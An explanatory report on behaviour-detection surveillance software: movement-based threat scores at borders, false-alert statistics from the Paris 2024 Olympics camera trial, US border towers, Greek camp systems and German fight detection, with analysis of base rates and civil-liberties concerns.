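The 57 targets were simulated figures instructed to walk in a loop, not threats. Inferring harmful intent from looping relies on an analogy with lying, which Milbredt and Rudolph took from earlier work. That work likened blinking to uncertainty about direction, and hesitant speech to unnecessary stops and starts. Blinking and hesitant speech are only weakly linked to deception, so there is little support for treating their walking equivalents as signs of harmful intent.

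Vora and colleagues also demonstrated their score on synthetic examples, which can show that the score rises when a path contains a turn or a detour. But the false positive rate depends on how often ordinary travellers take such paths, and synthetic examples cannot show that.

### Who else walks like that

Milbredt and Rudolph acknowledge that people walk fast to catch a flight, pace because they are bored and stand still because they are waiting for a friend. They add that experienced terrorists train to disguise their aim, and they leave it to an experienced officer to tell harmless behaviour from a threat. Harmless travellers could also show the three patterns in the border-hall score.

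| Pattern | Harmless travellers who may show it |
|---|---|
| Aimless turning | people who can't read the signs; parents following a toddler; travellers with dementia or poor sight |
| Unusual interest in staff | someone working up the courage to ask a question; a deaf traveller watching for instructions; a traveller worried about how a scanner will react to an implant |
| Avoiding staff | people who are afraid of dogs; people whom police have mistreated; wheelchair users taking a longer route to a lift |

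A traveller who is nervous around officials may either watch them or keep away from them, and both would count as suspicious.

Many of these travellers would show the pattern on every trip, so the same people would be flagged repeatedly. An average false positive rate can hide this. If the rate were 30% for 7% of travellers and 1% for everyone else, the overall rate would be about 3%. Tests with simulated passengers cannot reveal such a group unless the designer included it.

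### A movement score as part of a larger one

TRESSPASS, an EU-funded research project, designed a system to score travellers' risk partly from their walking patterns. According to the project's *White paper on standardisation for risk based border crossing points* (2022), one component converts video into paths and another searches the paths for relevant patterns. A third merges the findings with other data, which can include social media posts. The last compares the result with profiles of good-faith and bad-faith travellers and assigns each person a risk. Supporters say this would allow lighter checks for the many travellers who pose no significant threat.

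The white paper calls for standards on profiling and reports that the project found none. It also proposes performance measures for border posts, and lists the probability of a false alarm under passenger flow, next to waiting times. The heading for traveller experience and ethics includes the unfair distribution of impacts across social groups, but a post that inconvenienced every group equally could still satisfy that measure.

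The TRESSPASS project spent a day in November 2020 filming at Lelystad Airport in the Netherlands to get realistic footage for its tracking and behaviour software. Its *Lessons Learnt from Pilots* (2021) describes an April 2021 experiment in which border guards judged travellers' risk of irregular migration, either with the information in their current system or with risk indicators and scores added. The pilots used real guards but took place outside normal operations, so they could not show how many ordinary travellers the system would flag at a working border.

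The ethics report, *Updated framework for assessing direct ethical, legal and societal impact*, is more critical than the project's technical papers. It warns that behavioural analysis could discriminate against some groups of travellers and distribute false alarms unfairly, and that staff might rely too heavily on the automatic assessment. It favours checks that become stricter for everyone in a given situation, such as all passengers on one flight. The report does not include an assessment of the risk indicators because the project treated them as classified, so travellers cannot know which ways of walking would count against them.

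### Three ways to combine uncertain indicators

*Automatic threat evaluation for border security and surveillance* (2019), from the Dutch research institute TNO, compares methods for combining indicators that are vague or incomplete. TNO was working on drones and other low-flying objects near the Strait of Gibraltar, but the same methods could combine indicators about people.

Fuzzy reasoning gives each indicator a degree of suspicion between 0 and 1 and combines the degrees by rules. Commonly, the rule for "both of these" takes the lower value and the rule for "either of these" takes the higher. Bayesian reasoning starts from the base rate and multiplies the odds by how much more common each indicator is among threats than among harmless objects. Dempster-Shafer theory divides the weight of each indicator between "threat", "harmless" and "could be either", where the last category represents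 missing information.

To compare them, suppose that one object in 10,000 is a real threat and that two indicators point to a threat with weights of 0.6 and 0.5, leaving the rest of their weight unassigned. In Bayesian terms, the first is like an indicator that is 2.5 times as common among threats as among non-threats (1 ÷ 0.4), and the second is like one that is twice as common (1 ÷ 0.5).

| Method | Calculation | Result |
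|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy reasoning | lower or higher of 0.6 and 0.5 | suspicion of 0.5 or 0.6 |
| Dempster-Shafer without a base rate | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.8 for "threat", 0.2 unassigned |
| Bayesian | odds of 1 to 9,999, times 2.5, times 2 | probability of 0.05% |
| Dempster-Shafer with the base rate added | as above, with the base rate as a third piece of evidence | 0.05% |

The figures of 0.8 and 0.05% come from the same two indicators. An operator who read 0.8 as an 80% chance of a threat would overestimate the probability by a factor of 1,600. Dempster-Shafer theory gives the same answer as the Bayesian calculation once the designer adds the base rate, but without a base rate it will still produce a number that looks reliable.

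TNO worked out the Dempster-Shafer method in most detail because it represents unknown information separately from uncertainty. For each object, the system gives a suspect probability and an uncertainty value, and it alerts operators only when the probability passes a threshold and the uncertainty is acceptable. This improves on a single score because operators can see whether a suspicion rests on good evidence or on very little. The result still depends on the curves that convert a measurement such as speed or size into suspicion. A designer can base these curves on what smugglers' aircraft can do, but has much less evidence for deciding how suspicious it is for a pedestrian to turn round.

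The standard rule for combining evidence in Dempster-Shafer theory also assumes that the indicators are independent. If both respond to the same turn, the calculation counts one observation twice.

### A thousand indicators and 226 false alerts

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* tests whether requiring many indicators to match before a system raises an alert would protect innocent people. The system it tests has 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.005 probability of matching an innocent person by chance, and raises an alert at 15 matches.

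The probability that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators, chosen in advance, is about $3 \times 10^{-35}$. But the system accepts any 15, and there are about $7 \times 10^{32}$ ways to choose 15 indicators from 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, and the number of matches $X$ approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events:

$$P(X \ge 15) \approx 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{14} e^{-5}\,\frac{5^j}{j!} \approx 0.000226$$

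In a city of a million innocent people, that produces about 226 false alerts. If the city also contained ten real threats and the system caught them all, about 4% of its alerts would be right.

A false positive rate of 0.023% is very low for video software, and the operator could lower it further by raising the threshold. At a threshold of 20 matches, the expected number of false alerts in the city would fall below one. According to the paper, no change of threshold can prevent failure beyond a critical scale, but its own example has not reached that scale. A higher threshold would also miss more real threats, but the calculation models only innocent people and so does not estimate how many.

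The danger is greater if an agency adds indicators without changing the threshold. With 2,000 indicators, an innocent person would match ten on average, and about 83,000 people in the city would match at least 15. More indicators help only if they distinguish threats from harmless people and the agency adjusts the threshold accordingly.

These figures all assume that one match does not make another more likely. Movement indicators are unlikely to meet that condition, because a lost traveller turns, slows down, stops and looks around for staff, all for the same reason. Correlation leaves the average at five matches per person but concentrates the matches in fewer people, so more people reach 15. In an extreme case, the 1,000 indicators would form 200 groups of five, and all five in a group would always match together. Three groups would then be enough for an alert, and about 80,000 innocent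 people would trigger one instead of 226.

The paper uses what it calls a heuristic approximation to estimate the effect of milder correlations. By this estimate, a year of daily observations provides only about as much information as six independent ones if a person's habits persist for around 30 days. An agency could reduce the problem by counting each group of related indicators only once, but it would need data on ordinary travellers to identify the groups. The paper did not test its predictions on a working surveillance system because data from such systems are usually secret or proprietary.

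The calculation also assumes that people behave independently. A cancelled flight could send a whole hall of passengers pacing and searching for staff, setting off many alerts at once.

Even without correlation, people who are monitored more face disproportionately more false alerts. In another of the paper's examples, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and the system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 indicators. Heavier surveillance in one neighbourhood makes its residents four times as likely to match any given indicator. That neighbourhood has about 32,300 false alerts and the other about 1,400, a ratio of 23 to one.

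### Centaur and Hyperion in the Greek camps

Asylum seekers living in Greek camps are more exposed to surveillance cameras than people who only walk past them. Greece's Ministry of Migration and Asylum introduced two surveillance systems in the camps, Centaur and Hyperion. Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights group that asked the data protection authority to investigate both, describes Centaur as a security system that monitors the camps and their surroundings using cameras and "Artificial Intelligence Behavioral Analytics algorithms". Hyperion uses biometric data, checking fingerprints to control who enters and leaves, and does not assess whether anyone is dangerous.

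The term "behavioural analytics" could cover software that detects someone climbing a fence, or software that flags loitering or agitation. People who have waited months in a camp for an asylum decision have good reason to loiter and be agitated, so alerts for these behaviours would be useless to the guards even when accurate.

Even a low error rate is serious in a camp because people stay there for a long time. If software wrongly flagged 0.1% of residents each day, and the errors were independent from day to day, a resident would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alert in a year, compared with 0.1% for a traveller who crossed a border hall once. If the errors were not independent, a minority of residents would receive many of the alerts, perhaps because of how they walk or where they sit.

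The Hellenic Data Protection Authority learned of the plans for Centaur at the end of 2021. Homo Digitalis and other civil society organisations asked it to investigate in February 2022, and the Greek office of the UN refugee agency wrote to it that July. The authority's inquiry covered employees and aid workers in the camps as well as asylum seekers. The Greek investigative outlet Solomon had already revealed that the ministry designed and introduced both systems without the required privacy protections, according to its article *Heavy fine for the Ministry of Migration's surveillance systems* (2024).

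On 2 April 2024 the authority fined the ministry €175,000 and gave it three months to comply with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. According to *Ministry of Migration and Asylum receives administrative fine and GDPR compliance order*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, the fine was for failing to cooperate with the inquiry and for "substantially incomplete" impact assessments. In these assessments, an operator must work out beforehand how its use of personal data could harm people. Computer Weekly reports that the authority found the ministry had not carried out complete assessments before procuring the systems. Eleftherios Chelioudakis, a co-founder of Homo Digitalis, called the penalty the largest on a Greek public body since the GDPR took effect.

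The fine did not depend on whether the camera software worked, and the summary of the decision contains no count of correct or false alerts. A proper impact assessment would have had to cover how often guards might act on a false alert and what would then happen to the resident. It is unclear whether the ministry met the three-month deadline.

### Towers on the US land border

Along the US border with Mexico, software looks mainly for people in places where few are expected. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* (2026) describes one of the hundreds of autonomous towers there, a pole about nine metres tall on a hilltop near Redford, Texas, that can collect long-range video and thermal and infrared images. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said in The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024)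 that towers made by the defence company Anduril point their own cameras and use computer vision to detect, identify and track objects. Other manufacturers were trying to match this. A slide that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) presented in January 2024 shows a ground sensor detecting something and alerting a tower, whose software identifies, classifies and tracks it before staff take over.

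In its strategy for 2024 to 2028, quoted by The Intercept (2025), Border Patrol expects such technology to "detect, identify, and classify potential threats". The software looks for shapes that resemble people, cars or other "items of interest", so staff do not have to watch camera feeds around the clock. The word "threat" is used loosely here, because the software labels objects by category, such as person or vehicle, and does not rate how dangerous a person is.

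An alert can waste agents' time in two ways. The software may mistake a cow for a person, which an agent can usually correct by looking at the picture. Or it may correctly detect a person who turns out to be a rancher or a hiker, in which case the alert is accurate but not useful. The share of useful alerts depends on the base rate. If a tower detects 100 people in a week and 80 of them are crossing illegally, 80% of its alerts about people are useful. If illegal crossings fall by three quarters and the number of local people stays the same, that share drops to 50%, with no change in the software. This matters now because crossings are at a 50-year low, according to administration figures reported by The Marshall Project.

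The towers' contribution to that fall is uncertain. Kathleen Bush-Joseph of the Migration Policy Institute, a research group, told The Marshall Project that border infrastructure can steer people towards places where agents are waiting. But she attributed most of the fall to Mexican enforcement and the US government's deterrence campaign.

DHS policy is that the towers are not a "rights-impacting" use of AI because they only detect. EFF replies that they can take high-resolution images that the government could analyse later. The department's distinction is reasonable for the alert itself, since the label "person" does not identify anyone, but it is much weaker for stored footage. Immigration agents already use face recognition, first developed for border checks, on people in the interior of the country, so a picture of an unknown person may not stay anonymous.

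### Cameras at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach

CBP also has access to hundreds of cameras at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. *Video Analytics For Seaport Applications* (Castañón, Konrad and Vogt-Lowell, 2023) is a study for DHS of whether ordinary commercial software could monitor footage from some of them and alert staff. The researchers had only limited access to the ports' footage, so they used public cameras at other ports and local cameras overlooking the Charles River in Boston. Standard software detected and tracked people, boats and vehicles from as far as two miles away, at 60 frames a second. With added rules, it could raise an alert when a boat entered a restricted area, a vehicle parked illegally or a crowd gathered where it should not.

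The team chose not to develop software to recognise unusual actions. That would have required a large amount of training footage, which was not readily available, and a definition of the activities that CBP wanted to find. The designers of the border-hall score also had few real examples and used synthetic ones.

Castañón and colleagues showed that the software runs in real time but published no miss rate or false positive rate. They also raised a concern about scale, because one graphics processor could handle only two to four cameras. At that rate, 300 cameras would need 75 to 150 processors.

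### What the Homeland Security inventory reveals

DHS's published list of its AI uses is the main public guide to what these systems do. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* counted 198 uses in the 2024 edition, excluding classified tools. DHS posted the 2025 edition in January 2026 and updated it in July.

The inventory describes its video tools mostly as detection tools. According to FedScoop, an earlier edition listed a CBP system that checks photographs and video from field equipment for humans and reports the result to officers. Two other listed systems used machine vision to detect vehicles and to monitor live video. None of the three gives a person a threat score.

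DHS has scored people without using video. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has retired its "Hurricane Score", in use since 2019. The score used case information to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while living in the community during their immigration cases. DHS labelled the tool "high-impact", a term for AI systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

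Agencies must test high-impact AI tools before deployment, monitor their harmful effects and offer a way to appeal. These duties do not apply to a system that an agency decides is not high-impact. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 high-impact uses in law enforcement, and by July DHS had more than 50 across the department. In the July update, CBP moved a mobile identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and deleted what it had written about managing the tool's risks. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that DHS's file on a system gets thinner when the department lowers its risk rating.

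DHS does not treat every camera that only detects people as low-impact. The Coast Guard's now-retired tool for spotting people in distress in the water had a high-impact label, possibly because someone could die if the tool missed them. But it can also be dangerous if a border tower misses someone who is lost in the desert.

The inventory is much less informative about accuracy. The safeguards that FedScoop describes include testing before deployment, but not publishing the resulting error rates. The public therefore can't tell how often a tower mistakes an animal for a person, or how many of the people it detects are residents. GAO found that DHS was developing procedures to address the risk of bias in technologies that use AI, but had none that covered all its detection, observation and monitoring technology. The department's law enforcement agencies could ask its civil rights office for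 advice on bias, but they did not have to.

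## Event detection at the Paris 2024 Olympics

France tested behaviour detection on public cameras around the 2024 Olympics. The law that allowed the trial required an evaluation, so there are published counts of true and false alerts, which the Homeland Security inventory lacks. The software looked for eight predefined types of event, such as entry to a forbidden zone or a bag left on a platform, and did not rate individuals. Each alert gave the type of event, the camera and the time. An operator checked the image and decided whether to send anyone.

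The fullest account of the trial is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (January 2025). This evaluation committee included members of parliament, lawyers, computer scientists and representatives of the services that used the software.

### What the law allowed and barred

Several French towns had bought such software before it was clear whether it was legal. In 2022 the data protection authority, CNIL, said that only a specific law could authorise it. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 authorised it until 31 March 2025. Operators could run the software only on live images, and only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. They could also use it in the stations and vehicles serving those events.

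A decree of August 2023 listed the eight events:

- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- entry to a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- excessive crowd density
- an outbreak of fire

Fights, which German police look for with software in Mannheim, were not on the list.

The law barred face recognition, any other use of biometric data and any link to other files of personal data. The software could flag a suitcase but not search other cameras for the owner. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. Each use needed permission from the prefect, the state's local representative, and permission lasted a month at most. The Constitutional Council upheld these rules in May 2023, on condition that prefects withdraw permission as soon as the reasons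 for it no longer apply.

The interior ministry narrowed the trial further when it bought the software, excluding drones, because the technology was not mature enough, and products that keep learning while in use. A company called Wintics supplied the Paris police, the national railway SNCF and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, while Videtics supplied Cannes, the only town to take part. By the end of 2024 the four operators had used the software at 33 events, at a cost of about €880,000. At its largest, the trial covered around 70 places and 800 cameras.

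### Drawing zones and setting thresholds

The software needed separate settings for every camera. Staff drew a polygon over part of the picture, chose which events to look for inside it and set a threshold. For crowd density, the threshold might be more than ten people at a density of over five per square metre. The cameras had to stay still, since turning or zooming would put the polygon over a different piece of ground.

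Staff could also set a minimum interval between alerts of the same kind from the same zone. A long interval prevents repeated alerts about the same person, such as a cleaner, but it can also block the alert for a second event. RATP chose 30 seconds because its stations were busy. An official from the interior ministry had to be present when anyone changed the settings, so operators could not switch off a camera that kept raising false alerts on their own.

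Operators did not see which part of the picture had triggered an alert, whereas the Bangkok system draws a red box around the person. RATP would have liked a similar marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without a prompt. SNCF's approach is a sensible precaution against automation bias, though some operators found it hard to tell why an alert had appeared.

### What the operators counted

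RATP and SNCF published the most useful figures. In this table, the SNCF totals for 56 days include the Olympics.

| Operator and period | Event | True alerts | False alerts | False alert share | Useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | forbidden zone | 1,222 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | crowd density | 305 | 41 | 12% | 1 |
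| SNCF, Olympics | abandoned object | 102 | 168 | 62% | 21 |
| SNCF, 56 days | forbidden zone | 660 | 233 | 26% | not published |
| SNCF, 56 days | abandoned object | 206 | 423 | 67% | not published |

Alerts about forbidden zones and crowding were mostly correct, but most alerts about abandoned objects were wrong. SNCF also reported that over 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, which is inconsistent with its other figures. Even if all 660 correct forbidden-zone alerts had come during the Olympics, adding the 102 correct object alerts and five correct crowding alerts would give 767, or 78% of the 989.

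SNCF and RATP judged usefulness differently. SNCF's 21 useful alerts were for objects of a kind worth checking, such as luggage. RATP's 14 were cases that its operators passed to the security control room, about one in every 150 alerts. Over the whole trial, RATP passed on 62 cases. It describes all of them as interventions, but the committee writes that only a few led staff to intervene.

SNCF counted seven interventions, six for people in forbidden zones and one for an abandoned object. In the most serious case, the system alerted an operator to someone on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who had been getting under a train's power car. Police arrested the person further along. SNCF argues that an accident there could have disrupted trains to London for hours.

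The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. For the Paralympics, they reported 401 detections of crowding, 42 of them false, and 21 of people or vehicles going the wrong way, none of them false. They also reported seven detections of fire, three of them false, and two of crowd movements, both correct. The police considered 55 of these detections useful because they allowed the command room to act.

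That record looks much better than the metro's, but the list does not include forbidden zones. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue east of Paris, police used the software to watch a riverbank closed to the public. The committee noted many false alerts there from wind-blown branches, animals and insects.

The worst results came from the Cannes film festival in May 2024, where 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days. The single police officer on each shift received an alarm every 30 seconds on average. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, and none of these required anyone to go to the scene. Cannes did not publish how many alarms were technically correct. The people the software detected in forbidden zones were all security staff at the festival hall.

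Results in Cannes improved later in the year, at a music awards show, a marathon and the Christmas market. The town and Videtics had more time to prepare, chose cameras mounted lower and raised the thresholds. Officers who had called the first version discouraging were now satisfied, although they still saw many errors. At the marathon, the software had the permitted direction of travel reversed, and Videtics could not correct it before the race ended. There are no published counts for these events, so the evidence of improvement comes mainly from the officers' accounts.

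Nor did any operator count the harmless people who passed the cameras, so the false positive rate is unknown.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

Operators disagreed about what should count as a false alert. The committee distinguished between technical and operational false positives. A technical false positive is a software mistake, such as labelling a shadow as a suitcase. An operational false positive is an alert that matches the software's settings but is of no interest to staff, such as one for an authorised worker on the tracks.

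Some alerts are hard to classify as correct or false. If a traveller stands next to their suitcase but just outside the picture, the software reports an abandoned object. The suitcase is not abandoned, but no software could detect that from the picture, and the committee thought it reasonable to have an operator check.

The share of false alerts depends heavily on whether correct but unhelpful detections count as false. At SNCF, 62% of the object alerts were technical errors. Of the 102 objects detected correctly, 81 were cleaning or maintenance equipment, and counting these as false raises the figure to 92%. The difference is even larger for forbidden zones on the metro, where 21% of the alerts were technically false but more than 99% were not useful.

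The second way of counting is slightly biased against the software, because the Olympics brought an exceptional number of police, soldiers, transport staff and volunteers. Many were already standing where an alert might have sent them. At one stadium, the police had pointed a camera at a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The committee saw operational value mainly in places like Vaires-sur-Marne, which was too large for constant patrols but had cyclists and drones that could reach an intruder quickly. SNCF argued that the same software would find more on an ordinary day. The trial could not test this claim, because the law allowed the software only at major events.

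The transport companies had a practical reason to keep automatically detecting abandoned objects despite the errors. SNCF cordons off some 14,000 of these objects a year, and trains may not have to stop if an operator can find the owner on camera within minutes. One SNCF operator said the false alerts were no trouble because the reason for them was always clear.

### Why the software made mistakes

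Many errors came from flattening a three-dimensional scene into a two-dimensional image. When a passenger stands near the edge of a platform, the head and shoulders may overlap the tracks in the image, so the software reports a person on the tracks. Passengers getting on and off trains caused the same problem. Staff could reduce these errors by drawing a smaller detection zone, but it might exclude someone sitting on the platform edge, who is in danger.

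Weather and lighting also caused false alerts. Operators had calibrated the cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics, so they had to switch some cameras off for a time. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts for abandoned objects, 94 were for station furniture, including furniture that SNCF had added to the Gare du Nord for the Games, and 35 were for things like puddles, reflections and light.

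High cameras are safer from theft and damage, but people look small in their images and are harder to count in a dense crowd. Cameras that are too close do not show whole bodies. The software generally worked better in corridors than in open spaces, and it performed worse at night. Some temporary cameras sent their images over the mobile network, which could not always carry enough frames per second.

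The software was close to unusable for detecting fires and fallen people. Car headlights, police beacons, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise triggered false fire alerts. The Paris software could not distinguish a fallen person from an object of similar size, so the police dropped fall detection before the Games. In Cannes, the software once identified the pavement as a person on the ground.

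### People flagged as abandoned objects

The software also flagged seated or motionless people, notably homeless people, as abandoned objects. The committee considered this more serious than mistaking benches and bins for abandoned objects, but did not report how often it happened. At SNCF, furniture, puddles and light caused all but 39 of the false object alerts during the Olympics, so people could have caused at most 39.

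Like residents of the Greek camps, someone who spends the day in a station beside several bags may trigger false alerts repeatedly. The immediate harm is slight if the operator recognises a person and moves on. But each alert draws an operator's attention to someone who has done nothing wrong, and the law allows security staff to act on what they then see.

The committee found no discriminatory use in the trial and noted that stations were chosen based on the locations of the venues and main interchanges. But it accepted that the error could lead to closer surveillance of homeless people if someone misused the system. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, raised a similar concern that software might classify disabled people's equipment as forbidden objects.

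### Gun detection in Cannes

Only Cannes tested weapon detection, because Wintics did not consider its software good enough. During the film festival, the Videtics software raised false alerts for outstretched arms and for a person scratching their nose. It also missed some of the guns carried by police officers, especially those worn close to the body. Such misses usually go unnoticed, but Cannes could see these because the officers were known to be armed.

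With lower cameras and new settings, the software detected soldiers' rifles and children's toy pistols at the Christmas market. It still confused guns with bag straps and pushchairs. One weapon alert sent officers to the funfair, where they found a blunt katana that someone had won at a stall. No other alert in the Cannes trials led officers to check on the spot.

An alert about a soldier's rifle shows that the software can recognise a gun, but it gives the police nothing to act on. A realistic toy gun is harder to deal with, because an officer may need to approach to be sure, which can be dangerous for whoever is holding it. Staff at American schools who rely on similar alarms face the same problem. A camera also cannot detect a concealed weapon, so the police would have to arrive very soon after someone drew one.

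### Missed events

The operators rarely checked for missed events, citing a lack of time and staff. SNCF compared the alerts with incidents that staff had reported to its command post and found no missed events of the kinds it was looking for. That check covered only incidents that somebody noticed. There was serious crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, but none of the cameras set to measure density had a view of it.

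The Paris police made no systematic checks. When the software at Vaires-sur-Marne detected two police patrols, the committee had to ask whether there had been other patrols that day. The police checked and found none. The committee also wanted staff to stage intrusions or deliberately leave bags behind. RATP considered having its own staff simulate a crowd movement in a closed station but dropped the idea because it was unsure whether the law allowed it.

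Some operators also set thresholds so high that the software was unlikely to raise an alert. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF's 100% accuracy for crowd density during the Games is based on five alerts. Without a miss rate, neither result shows that the software would detect a dangerous crowd.

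### Civil liberties

The committee concluded that the trial did not infringe civil liberties in its design or operation. The software used no biometric data, operators kept to the permitted places and purposes, and they deleted footage within the legal limits. The committee found no sign that people stayed away because of the cameras.

It did find some failings. On 25 July 2024, the Paris police prefect signed the permission to use the software at the start of the Olympics, but the prefecture published it five days later, when the software was already running. Anyone who wanted to challenge it in court lost those five days. The posters informing the public were often too small to notice, and only 32 people visited SNCF's web page about the trial during the Olympics.

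Before the Games, France's national human rights commission (CNCDH) warned in a unanimous opinion, *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), that automation bias would lead operators to carry out the machine's instructions more than check them. Metro operators do not appear to have obeyed the software blindly, since they took no further action on more than 99% of alerts. But they were constantly reminded that the software could be wrong or irrelevant. More accurate software would give them less reason to doubt it, so the commission's warning could become more relevant as the technology improves.

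The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights group, told the committee that the software did process biometric data, because a person's gait can identify them. The committee replied that the software used no identifying features, not even clothing colour. It acknowledged that an operator could follow a flagged person from camera to camera by eye. It called the legal point disputed and accepted the practice for the time being.

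Digital rights campaigners saw the Olympics as a pretext for introducing a technology that would lead to face and emotion recognition. The committee reached its favourable finding without addressing this objection, which it considered a political question outside its remit. Its own interviews give the campaigners some support. Metro staff wanted the software to find unlicensed street vendors, SNCF operators suggested an automatic real-time search for individuals, and Cannes wanted to track number plates.

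In a survey of 1,005 people conducted for the committee, 81% favoured AI cameras that spot risky situations without identifying anyone, but 62% expected the use of AI to make general surveillance commonplace.

### The extension of the trial

Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, reviewed the trial for the Senate's law committee a month before it was due to end. According to the Sénat's summary, they found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and favoured more testing. Parliament then added an extension of the trial to a transport security law, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The trial had already expired by then.

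The government tried again to extend the trial through its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Supporters in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, argued that the 2024 operators had too little time to choose and calibrate the software, and that a longer trial would show what it could do. The trial period proposed in the bill ended before the 2030 Games.

Allemand, Vicot and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement n° CL3*, proposed allowing the software only during the 2030 Games themselves, but the law committee rejected the proposal. LDH told a group of senators in a letter, *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025), that the bill's security articles would seriously violate fundamental freedoms. In the full debate (*Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025*, 2025), opponents objected that private companies design and manage the algorithms without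 real public control. They added that some towns were already using such software illegally. The evaluation committee had heard similar reports and urged the authorities to stop the practice.

Negotiators from the two houses kept the extension and agreed on additional ethical support for the staff involved, according to the Sénat's account of their meeting. The Assemblée nationale adopted the final text on 3 February 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, 2026), and the Sénat adopted it two days later (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, 2026).

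The software therefore remains on trial, and the trial is due to end in 2027, more than two years before the Winter Games. The right-wing UDR group has since proposed an amendment to a later bill in the Assemblée nationale that would move the end date to 2030. The amendment would also let permission for the software last as long as permission for the cameras, instead of a month at a time.

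## Detecting blows and kicks in Mannheim, Hamburg and Berlin

Police in Mannheim have been working since December 2018 on software to detect fights, which were not on the French list of events. The software comes from Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute in Karlsruhe. Hamburg has tested the same software, and Berlin is preparing its own system. On 1 June 2026, the interior committee of Berlin's parliament questioned the Berlin project's leader and two of its critics. The verbatim record, Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll* (2026), contains much of what is publicly known about the projects in all three cities.

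### From person to stick figure

*Human Activity Recognition* (Schabacher and Spallinger, 2025), by two media scholars at Mainz, describes how the software works. Like the Bangkok system, it draws a box around each person and marks points on the body, but it then joins the points into a stick figure. It filters the stick figures' movements for anything unusual and classifies what remains, for example as a punch or a kick. If enough such movements accumulate within a set period, an officer receives an alert, looks at the picture and either dismisses it or passes it to the dispatchers. If too few accumulate, the software deletes the data after a short time, such as a minute.

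Because the software relies on the body points, it has to locate them accurately even when people overlap or move fast. A camera delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, and computing time grows with the number of people in view. A live system therefore has to give up some accuracy to process the images in time.

Real footage of assaults is scarce, and action films are too well lit and neatly framed to replace it. Police trainers therefore acted out scripted punches, kicks and knife attacks in front of Mannheim's cameras, holding up a red card to mark the start and end of each take. In 2020 they recorded 136 scenes, about 120 of them fights. The software was also trained on real alerts that officers had confirmed, and a newer version was trained partly on 3D models.

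### The developer's claims

Markus Müller, who leads the project for Fraunhofer, told the Berlin committee that the software does not detect anomalies, and doubted that anyone could define an abnormal movement. The network is trained to recognize hitting, kicking and choking, and reacts to nothing else. It would not flag someone walking through a shopping street with a rifle raised, though Müller wants to add that next.

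This is hard to reconcile with the filter for unusual movements that Schabacher and Spallinger describe, though the software may have changed since. With the filter, the software would still count as behaviour detection as long as an alert requires a match with one of the trained movements. The filter would have more effect on missed attacks, because an attack it classed as normal would never reach the classifier.

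Müller also said that a stick figure has no identity, sex, skin colour or religion. Using stick figures removes one source of discrimination, since the classifier cannot learn to associate skin colour with violence, but it does not make people anonymous. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, pointed out that the cameras still record ordinary video, and the time stamps link each stick figure to it. A stick figure also preserves a person's gait, which can identify them.

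Müller's third claim is that police cannot protect privacy this well without AI, because conventional cameras record shoppers as well as people who are fighting. The project aims for a "black monitor" that stays dark until the software detects something. By April 2025 Mannheim's police were running one alongside their ordinary screens, according to *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025), an answer from the state's interior ministry. As long as the ordinary screens stay on, officers can still watch everyone. In Hamburg the software came with more human viewing. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology, told the committee that officers there used to keep an eye on the square while doing paperwork, and that the police have since set up a control room just for watching it.

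The hope is that a patrol will arrive within a minute or two, before a scuffle leads to a serious injury or a killing, though Müller does not claim that the software can prevent the first blow. The aim is reasonable, but it depends on the software detecting fights that officers or passers-by would have reported later or not at all.

### Mannheim: eight years without an error count

The software ran on three of Mannheim's cameras in 2022, 16 in 2024 and 40 by February 2025. In *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2023), the interior ministry called the software's results "very reliable and robust". According to the same document, the software was not ready for the market and nobody kept standardised records of its alerts. The ministry therefore could not say how many alerts had been correct, and no published evidence supports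 its assessment.

The project was due to end in 2023. The ministry extended it to the end of 2026, citing the pandemic and the slow work of preparing training data. It expects a final evaluation, involving scientists, in early 2027.

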